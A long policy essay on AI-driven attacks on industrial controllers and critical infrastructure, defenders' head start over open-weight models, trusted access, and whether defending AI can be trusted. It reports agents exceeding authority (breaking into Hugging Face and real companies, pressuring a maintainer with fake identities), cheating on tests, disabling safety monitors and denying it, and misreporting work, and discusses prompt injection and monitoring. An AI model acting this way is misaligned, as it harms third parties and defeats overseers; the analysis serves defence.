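CISA, the FBI and other American agencies warned on 19 August that attackers were using AI against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that switch industrial machines on and off. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* summarises their advisory. The attackers looked for Siemens controllers reachable from the internet and used AI to write programs for breaking into them. The agencies believe the attackers were mostly studying their targets to prepare for later attacks. Factories, waterworks, energy companies and food producers all use these controllers.

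Researchers at the security company Forescout tested how much skill such an attack still needs by using AI to adapt an attack on one model of industrial controller to work on another. This took eight and a half hours and cost $536 in AI fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. The AI often followed false leads, and experts had to redirect it. A novice probably could not have done this, but someone with moderate skill might now manage work that used to need a specialist.

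The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated industrial site to test what AI can do without such help. The model has to break in, move through the network and disrupt a physical process. Early in 2026, the best models completed only a few steps. By May, AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in some attempts.

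A simulation like this has no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Real plants also have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure valves, that work whatever the computers do. But some real targets are easier to attack than the simulation, because their owners have connected controllers directly to the internet, which lets an attacker skip most of the steps.

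### What AI can do for an operator

An operator first needs to know what equipment it has. The agencies' advisory recommends an immediate inventory, and warns that owners may not realise a contractor's remote connection has exposed their controllers. AI could compile this inventory from purchase records, engineering drawings and network traffic. It should monitor the traffic rather than send test messages, because an unexpected message can crash an old controller.

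AI could then work out which software flaws matter. According to IPinfo, the main US database added more than 17,000 flaws a month in October and November, about four times the 2025 average. No small waterworks can read them all. Most concern software it doesn't own, and many of the rest are in machines that an attacker can't reach. An AI with an accurate inventory could pick out the few that would let somebody on the internet control a pump, so that staff can fix those at the next shutdown.

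Operational technology is in one way easier to monitor than an office network, because a controller tends to exchange the same few messages all day, so a new kind of command stands out. Attackers know this, and those described in the advisory used AI to build tools that imitate ordinary monitoring software.

Dream says that the php2shell attackers went from their first connection to lasting control of a firewall in under 15 minutes. An engineer who is asleep at home can't respond that quickly, but software could cut a connection in seconds. If the alarm is false, cutting the link between a plant and its offices does little harm as long as the plant can run without it, but shutting down the plant might leave a city without water. An operator could let AI cut the link automatically and leave the decision to shut down the plant to a person.

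AI can also help staff practise recovering from an attack. In 2021 criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's public health service. They handed over the decryption key within a week, but restoring the systems took about four months. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 servers and can restore 20 a day. A full recovery would take 50 days, but if 60 of the servers run the emergency department, laboratories and operating theatres, staff could restore those first, in three days. They would need to know beforehand which servers depend on which others. AI could map these dependencies and test the recovery plan on a copy of the network.

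### Separation, manual controls and spares

Disconnecting equipment can be quicker than patching it. On 11 and 12 October attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets. A few days earlier, IPinfo had counted 1,324 control pages in France for Danfoss, a common brand, that could be reached from the internet. By 10 November the count had fallen by 90%, to 131, because owners had responded to the attack by taking their systems offline rather than updating them. Researchers published six new flaws in Danfoss controllers the next day, but hardly any more owners disconnected theirs.

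A plant can permanently separate its control network from the internet. If engineers need to see its data from outside, they can install a one-way link, which sends data out but physically can't let commands in. This protects old controllers that nobody can patch. It costs money and is less convenient, since contractors can no longer make repairs remotely, and it doesn't stop an insider or an infected laptop that somebody brings into the building.

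Manual controls limit the damage when an attacker gets in. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand. Manual controls would also help if saboteurs cut the communication cables or set fire to the control room. But a company that has replaced its local staff with remote control may have nobody left who can operate the equipment by hand.

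Large transformers, which change the voltage on the main power lines, are a harder problem. Manufacturers build them to order, which often takes more than a year, and moving one requires special vehicles. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The power company avoided a major blackout by sending electricity along other routes, though repairs took almost a month. A region with fewer alternative routes would need spares. These can replace transformers damaged by gunfire, a cyberattack or a storm. AI could help decide where to keep the spares, but it can't do much about a shortage of factories.

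Offline backups do the same for data. Attackers who encrypt a hospital's files usually try to destroy the backups first, but they can't reach a copy that isn't connected to anything. A copy kept in another building will also survive a fire or a bomb at the hospital. Staff also need working computers to restore the backup to, and should test it regularly, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete.

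### What governments have announced and what works

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July. It is meant to use AI to help find and check flaws in critical infrastructure, and to coordinate their repair. Participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says the programme mainly coordinates rather than ordering companies to fix flaws.

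CISA and the Treasury have launched software that receives reports of software flaws, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Valid reports then go into CISA's existing system for contacting software makers. This could relieve maintainers, such as curl's, who have more reports than they can read. It doesn't help a waterworks that has no staff to install the resulting patches. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

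Britain's National Cyber Shield is at an earlier stage. Security minister Dan Jarvis called it a "generational endeavour", according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. He wants AI that can find and repair flaws at machine speed. The 2026 Budget gave the first phase £60 million, including £25 million for a fund for British innovation, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The money will also pay for planning a scheme in which companies could test new defences under relaxed or adapted rules. James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, points out that nobody yet knows when the Shield's tools will be deployed or how far they will act without human oversight.

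The same Budget provides £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV) within the NCSC. The centre is supposed to use AI to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. It has the clearest precedent of the British plans, since IPinfo and Censys already scan the internet for exposed systems. IPinfo's scan found the French refrigeration controls about five days before the attacks. A public body with the same information could have phoned the supermarkets, though the response to the later Danfoss warning suggests many owners would have ignored the call.

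The hosting companies got better results because they didn't rely on their customers to act. Governments could copy this by paying a shared team to maintain the computers of many small waterworks. The team would still have to wait for manufacturers and planned shutdowns, and anyone who broke into its systems might reach every waterworks it maintained. But it could disconnect exposed controllers within days, and a town wouldn't need to hire its own security expert.

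## How long is the defenders' head start, and can hardening replace limits on access?

How much time defenders have depends on how long the developer of a new model can keep its dangerous abilities from everyone else. A team that can disconnect exposed controllers within days can act before attackers get the latest AI, but one that has to wait for a yearly shutdown may be too late.

### Where the head start comes from

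When a developer finds a dangerous ability in a new model, it can offer that ability only to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Other companies then catch up by working out similar training methods, buying better chips, or training their own models on the stronger model's answers (distillation). The defenders' head start ends when one of these companies publishes an equally strong open-weight model.

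Researchers estimate the head start by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it in tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

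In July, the British government's AI testers at AISI estimated that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at attacking software, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

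The newest estimate is slightly longer. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months as of 16 October, based on GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks, but found it six months behind in general ability. These organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

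The lag may be longer after an unusually large advance. AISI counts Mythos Preview among the biggest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and says its estimate of the lag can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match it. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, they would have matched it between early August and early November. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model that outperforms GLM-5.2. In a joint British and American test, it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

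AISI also warns against applying its results to other fields, and the evidence in biology is thinner. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Most specialised biological design tools are already open, so defenders have little or no head start with them.

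The lag is also only a rough guide to how much time a particular defender has. A company that waits three months for access to a restricted model has only one month left of a four-month head start. Attackers may also get the ability early by stealing a closed model or bypassing its safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of methods that reliably bypass the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can repair a closed model, however, when it learns of such a method.

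When open-weight models catch up, they may also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28. An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the older closed model.

### What defenders can finish in time

The table compares the head start with the time that several defences need. It reuses the earlier examples of plants that shut down once a year and a city that equips 20 of its 10,000 public buildings a week. It also assumes that the plants' shutdown dates are spread evenly over the year. The vaccine's time starts when scientists have the pathogen's genome, and the other times when defenders get the new AI model.

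| Defence | Time needed | Progress after 4 months | Progress after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch that a hosting company installs | 2 to 10 weeks to write, about 2 days to install | Nearly all systems protected | Nearly all systems protected |
| Software patch that each owner installs | 2 to 10 weeks to write, then often left uninstalled | Many systems still exposed | Many systems still exposed |
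| Update to industrial equipment | 2 weeks to write, then an average wait of 6 months | About 30% of plants updated | About 54% of plants updated |
| New vaccine | 326 days to first authorisation for Covid-19 | None authorised | None authorised |
| Air filters in public buildings | Almost 10 years | 3.5% of buildings equipped | 6% of buildings equipped |

Only patches that a company installs for its customers fit comfortably within the head start, and even for those, the table describes a single flaw. Almost seven months into Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A seven-month head start was far too short to fix most of the thousands of flaws found in that time.

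Some emergency measures also fit within the head start, such as disconnecting exposed controllers or handing out respirators a city has already stockpiled. But air filters, large stocks of respirators and spare transformers can take longer to put in place than any head start measured so far. Governments would have to order them before anyone demonstrates the AI ability they are meant to protect against.

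Nobody can design a vaccine specifically for an unknown virus, so a longer head start wouldn't let defenders finish one early. It would give them more time to prepare factories and trials, and to test vaccines that protect against whole groups of viruses. Biological attackers need time to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which may give defenders extra months after an open-weight model appears, whereas an attacker with a stronger hacking model can start using it the same day.

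### What happens when attackers catch up

By the time attackers can download a model as capable as a restricted one, defenders usually have a newer one. In software, this could give defenders a lasting advantage, because they could search their programs with each new model and fix the flaws before attackers got a model that could find them.

Whether this works depends on whether the time needed to find and fix a flaw, D, is shorter than the lag, L. If it is, defenders will have removed most of the flaws by the time attackers get tools for finding them. If not, the flaws are open to attack for about D − L. With a four-month lag, an industrial plant that takes 28 weeks to install an update would be exposed for about 11 weeks. A seven-month lag would protect that plant, but not plants that have to wait longer for a shutdown to install the update. These gaps would recur with each new generation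 of models.

A newer model helps much less where trials, factories or planned shutdowns cause most of the delay, as they do for vaccines and industrial equipment. It might still help a plant's operator notice a break-in.

Even in software, a newer model is little help to someone who hasn't installed a published fix. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used published fixes for Firefox to build working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and each attack needed one click from the victim. Defenders may have months to find an unknown flaw before attackers can, but once they publish a fix, they may have less than a day to get it installed.

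### Who gets early access

Developers try to preserve the head start through trusted access, which gives vetted defenders abilities that the public can't use. Anthropic does this by releasing the same model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. It blocks some risky requests about computer security and biology and passes them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, has some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

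By late November, Anthropic had wider access arrangements for its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Verified security teams can also use advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, while other users get those models with more safeguards.

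OpenAI has a similar system, with programmes called Daybreak for computer security and Rosalind Biodefense for biology. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

These programmes started with large organisations. Cyber Security News reported that Glasswing had about 200 members by June, including US government agencies and technology companies. By then, Anthropic had extended it to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, but most countries still had no members. Anthropic said it would next prioritise more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

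Organisations outside the programmes still benefit when a member fixes a product they use. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic in a poor country can install the same update as a bank in New York. But a health ministry that paid a local company to write its patient-record system can't expect Microsoft to search that system for flaws. The ministry would have to apply for access itself, and it may have no security team to do so. Using a Mythos model also normally requires letting Anthropic keep the data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some governments and hospitals may refuse.

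Small groups of maintainers can get help without using the restricted model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and says Mythos 5 now runs in the Claude Security scanning tool. The tool helps teams that lack a good scanner more than those with too few people to read the reports.

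A defender can also lose access. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners because of US export controls, Cyber Security News reports. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A power company outside the US that depended on the model would have had to defend itself without it until the US government allowed access again. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) adds that access to models now affects which security companies have a competitive advantage.

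### When safeguards block defenders

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to use leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

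A better filter can't fully solve this problem, because an attack log contains the same commands whoever submits it. And even a low error rate blocks many defenders when most users are legitimate. If a model has 1,000 legitimate security users for every attacker, and its filter stops 95% of attackers but wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate users, it will block about 21 defenders for every attacker it stops.

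Verifying users' identities works better, but it has to happen before the emergency. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, draws a stronger conclusion. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do "without issue". He cites a developer who claims that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to, although nobody seems to have verified this. Sacks has a good point about abilities that any attacker can already download, since refusing to help defenders with them barely hinders attackers. His argument is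 much weaker for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. If the leading American companies dropped their safeguards, attackers would get those abilities immediately instead of several months later.

### Whether to restrict dangerous abilities

The strongest case for restricting access comes from people who doubt that hardening can work in time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that governments should keep AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear material.

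They accept that society should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence. But, like Moulange, they think attackers have the advantage in biology. They think attackers also have it in critical infrastructure, because the owners are slow to install patches, though they make an exception for programs that update often, such as Chrome. They warn against relying on defence by citing the American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never became reliable.

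Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, that developers protect their models from theft, and that companies add safeguards against misuse.

The time each defence needs supports their diagnosis, since most vaccines, industrial updates and building refits would arrive too late if defenders had only four to seven months. But their remedy has a similar problem, because restrictions that last only that long wouldn't give these defences enough time either. Protecting a model from theft doesn't stop another company from building an equally capable one and publishing it. Controls on chips could slow that company down, but governments would have to maintain them for years, and the countries where open-weight developers work would have to cooperate.

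Still, a modest delay can be valuable. If plants install updates during a yearly shutdown, each extra month lets about another 8% of them update before attackers catch up. In the same month, the city in the table could equip fewer than 1% of its public buildings.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that the cost of matching a new AI ability falls too quickly for governments to contain it for long, so society should use the delay as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. This seems realistic, given how quickly open-weight models have been catching up. But the buffer is long enough for only the fastest defences, so preparation for the others would have to start earlier. Governments could start when they see an ability coming, which in biology would mean acting on the warnings they already have. They would then risk spending money on a danger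 that turns out to be smaller than expected.

Supporters of open-weight models think broad access is itself a good defence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Open models also cost less, work without sending data to anyone, and can't suddenly become unavailable as Mythos 5 did. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. According to The Next Web, he says a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

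Each description is accurate for the defenders it covers. Hugging Face has engineers who could set up a model and fix the flaw themselves, whereas a hospital often has to wait for a manufacturer. Broad access therefore strengthens defence most where skilled people control the software and can change it quickly. It does little to speed up vaccine trials or put filters in buildings, but it would give biological attackers the same help as everyone else. Hugging Face's defence used a model several months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that defenders can gain a lot from open models even if developers delay releasing their most dangerous capabilities.

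Hardening might eventually replace limits on access for software that companies can search thoroughly for flaws and update automatically. It can't yet do so for biology or old industrial equipment, and restricting access for a few months won't change that by itself. Developers and governments would have to keep limiting access to the most dangerous abilities while somebody builds the defences that take longer.

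*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks, and that governments invest in society's preparedness at the same time. Under such a rule, developers could publish a model that was good at finding software flaws once major software companies had used it to repair their products. They would have to wait much longer to publish a model that could guide a biological attack. Since general-purpose models often have both abilities, a developer might have to leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data before publishing it.

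A company that waits can still publish its model later, but it can't take a model back once it's published. It is hard to get every leading developer to wait, though. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models so far doesn't cover open-weight ones, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

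## Can the defending AI be trusted, and who would control it?

A defender who gets early access to a restricted model gains months of useful time, but also lets that model into laboratories and networks and comes to rely on the company that supplies it.

### Why defence depends on alignment

A misaligned defending AI could cause more harm than the attackers, because it would have the skills they want and more access than most of them ever get. An AI that repairs critical software has to find the same flaws an attacker would look for, and it needs permission to change the code. An AI that designs vaccines against altered viruses has to know which alterations make a virus more dangerous.

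An attacker might also hijack the defending AI through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the AI will read. AI models sometimes follow such instructions. A defending AI is especially exposed because most of its work is reading suspicious code, attack logs and messages from strangers.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) want defenders to build AI agents that can attack. They argue that safeguards do nothing to stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model, and that defenders can't predict how large-scale attacks will happen without trying them. They would confine the attacking agents to audited test networks (cyber ranges) and use the results to train agents that only defend.

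The first half of this proposal is hard to dispute, since Project Glasswing's models already find flaws as an attacker would. The second half is weaker, because an agent that understands a flaw well enough to repair it will usually have a good idea of how to exploit it. "Defensive-only" therefore describes what the agent is willing to do more than what it can do. Zhuo and colleagues also wrote the proposal in February, before several AI agents attacked real organisations from inside test networks.

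Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI would have different motives from a human enemy and might be impossible to deter or threaten. An attacker who does not fear death poses a similar problem, but the defenders would have given the AI access themselves. Defending against misuse therefore requires progress in alignment, and nobody knows how long that will take.

Attackers make it difficult to delay using AI for defence. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose AI wrecks a system by mistake loses little, but a hospital whose AI does the same could harm its patients. When Chismon wrote in September, there had been no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. By 24 November, his organisation was reporting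 a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks, according to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*.

Nidhi Aggarwal, a former executive at the security company HackerOne, says companies know they can't secure their systems without AI but don't yet know how to adopt AI agents safely (Higgins, *AI agents introduced added danger, insecurity in 2026*).

### What AI agents did in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of how well they could exploit software. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with the testing organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack. No human had told them to attack anyone. They were looking for ways to pass the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

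OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that was running with reduced safeguards. Tasks that looked impossible seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. This matters for defence because somebody may well ask an AI to secure a system that can't be fully secured, and a safe defender would have to report that it had failed.

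Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. An attacker who could get a message to a defending AI might exploit the same weakness.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. They therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise.

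The three models involved each responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected the same, then reasoned its way back to believing the target was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems reasonable for the model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

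The third disclosure came from AISI, the British government's testers. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

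### What the tests leave open

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

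An ordinary company using AI to check its software would work under different conditions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Vetted defenders fall between the public and the testers, because trusted access gives them models with some safeguards lifted.

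The rates in these tests are therefore weak evidence of how often a defending AI would misbehave. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rates probably differ so much because the exercises were different and the organisations counted different things.

Even a low rate of agents exceeding their authority could matter if defenders use AI enough. As an illustration, if normal safeguards cut AISI's 8% a hundredfold, a service that ran 100,000 jobs a day would still have about 80 such cases a day. Most might be harmless, but one could involve the controls of a power station.

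There is also some evidence from real work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that one then denied it. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The problem is therefore not confined to one company, but we can't calculate how often it occurs without knowing how many jobs went well.

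It is unclear whether newer models are safer. Anthropic's newest model behaved best of the three, though Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. The model was also worse than its predecessor at telling users accurately what it had done.

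Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI's choice between a more persistent model and one that reliably avoids unauthorised actions. Defenders face the same choice. They want an AI that keeps looking for a flaw after a person would have given up, but persistence also led agents to break into other people's systems. Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying too hard to do what somebody had asked. That is less sinister than a model turning against its users, but it could still shut down a hospital.

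OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is mildly encouraging because it shows a developer can detect this kind of fault and give up a product over it. But OpenAI has written that it does not think the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

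### Checking the work without trusting the AI

Defenders may not have to solve alignment first, because they can check much of what an AI produces without trusting it. How well this works depends on the task:

| Defensive work | What people can check | How reliable the check is | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a program meets its specification | Every step, using a simple program | Very high, but only for what the specification covers | As long as needed |
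| Software patch | Test results and the changed lines | Good against mistakes, weaker against sabotage | Days or weeks |
| Vaccine | Its effects on volunteers | High for common effects, low for rare or delayed ones | Months |
| Decision to isolate a network during an attack | Very little until afterwards | Low | Seconds or minutes |

A machine-checked proof comes closest to removing the need to trust the AI, provided people write the specification themselves or read it carefully. Otherwise, a dishonest AI could leave out a crucial property. Writing or reading the specification is much less work than reading the proof.

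Tests are better at finding accidental mistakes in a patch than deliberate sabotage. If a malicious patch opens a back door only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of including that number. A person who reads the changed lines has a much better chance of noticing something odd, especially if the patch is short. The maintainer in AISI's incident caught the malicious code this way, but many maintainers already have more reports than they can read. Having people check patches means defenders don't have to trust the AI, but it uses the skilled labour that they wanted AI to replace.

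A second AI could do some of the reading. It would help most if it came from a different developer, since two copies of one model might miss the same problems or follow the same hidden instruction.

A vaccine trial measures what happens to people, so it works the same whether a person or an AI designed the vaccine. If 15,000 volunteers receive the vaccine, a side effect that strikes one person in 5,000 has a 95% chance of appearing. A side effect that strikes one in 100,000 has only a 14% chance, and a harm that takes years to develop would not appear. Scientists would also have to check the AI's work before the trial, because an AI that controlled laboratory equipment could make something dangerous long before then.

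Decisions a defending AI makes in real time are the hardest to check. Eurasia Review describes a case, reported by Microsoft, in which an AI agent went from searching for exposed passwords to extracting cloud secrets within five minutes. A defending AI that waited for a person's approval might act too late. But if it could act without approval, an attacker might set off alarms so that it shuts down a hospital.

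Operators can limit the harm by deciding in advance what the AI may do on its own, such as cutting a plant's link to its offices but not shutting the plant down. A separate, simple program should enforce these limits, since an agent that can edit its own restrictions may remove them. Eurasia Review recommends putting similar rules where the data is stored, so that the system blocks unauthorised requests without relying on an AI's judgement, even before anyone has identified an attack.

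Monitoring can also catch agents while they work. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it concluded this after studying the incident, and the next one may look different. In October's cases, the agents disabled monitoring they had access to, so defenders should keep monitoring out of their agents' control. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

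None of these checks shows what an AI has left out. If a model reports 99 flaws and conceals the hundredth, all 99 reports will pass inspection. Defenders could hide known flaws in the code, as DARPA did in its contest, and see whether the AI reports them. If it concealed a random tenth of what it found, it would have an 88% chance of leaving out at least one of 20 planted flaws. But a clever model might recognise the planted flaws, so running several unrelated models on the same code and comparing their reports would be a useful second test.

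Defenders can therefore already use imperfectly aligned AI for proofs and, with enough reviewers, for patches and vaccine designs. They have much less reason to give it unsupervised control of important systems. But supervision slows their response, which does the most harm in emergencies where speed matters most.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom's last resort against small groups depends even more heavily on AI that nobody can easily check. In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it finds signs that somebody is preparing a weapon, a human officer reviews the recording and decides whether to intervene.

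Bostrom thinks that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, only very thorough surveillance could stop practically every attack in advance. Anyone who rejected this surveillance would then have to accept the destruction of cities, which he thinks most people would find worse than losing their privacy. He does not recommend building this system now.

He also accepts that the system could help a tyrant take and keep power, and warns that even preparing it carries this risk. He suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must agree before it can operate, and so that officials see only the information they legitimately need.

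Those safeguards would have to last as long as the danger, under every future government. The system would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged each of the world's eight billion people just once a decade, officers would have about 2.2 million false alarms to review each day. If a thousand people a year planned an attack and the system stopped 99.9% of them, one a year would still get through.

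Buterin would avoid giving anyone this power by protecting potential victims rather than hunting down attackers. Defences such as air filters don't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous, and a government can't easily use them to find dissidents. If one filter fails, the filter in the next building still works, whereas a single fault in a worldwide surveillance system could affect everybody.

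Buterin's approach still needs some authority. A city might have to require filters by law because they mostly benefit people other than the building's owner. But making an owner install a filter gives the city far less power than recording everything the owner says. The approach fails where nobody knows how to protect the target, and Bostrom's argument is strongest there.

Biology doesn't currently fit that description, because some physical defences exist and the materials are still hard to get. DNA suppliers screen orders, and monitoring materials this way is far less intrusive than monitoring the population. If AI made dangerous biology possible with ordinary kitchen supplies, monitoring materials would no longer work, and it would be much harder to choose between Bostrom's and Buterin's approaches.

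### Who owns the protection

Even without a surveillance system, a few companies could gain a great deal of power because everyone needs their models for defence. Most of the restricted models described so far belong to Anthropic or OpenAI, and both answer to the US government. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) advises the European Union to invest in its own AI defences and reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models. Mythos 5 was suspended in June because of US export controls, which shows the risk of this dependence. A supplier or its government could also threaten suspension to win concessions on an unrelated issue.

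If many countries depend on the same AI, a single failure can affect them all at once. Suppose 100 countries protect their power grids with the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody compromises it. On average, all 100 grids would be exposed together once every hundred years. If each country used an independent model with the same 1% risk, about one grid a year would be exposed, and the other 99 countries could help. The average number of exposed grids per year is the same in both cases, but the world could recover much more easily when they are exposed one at a time.

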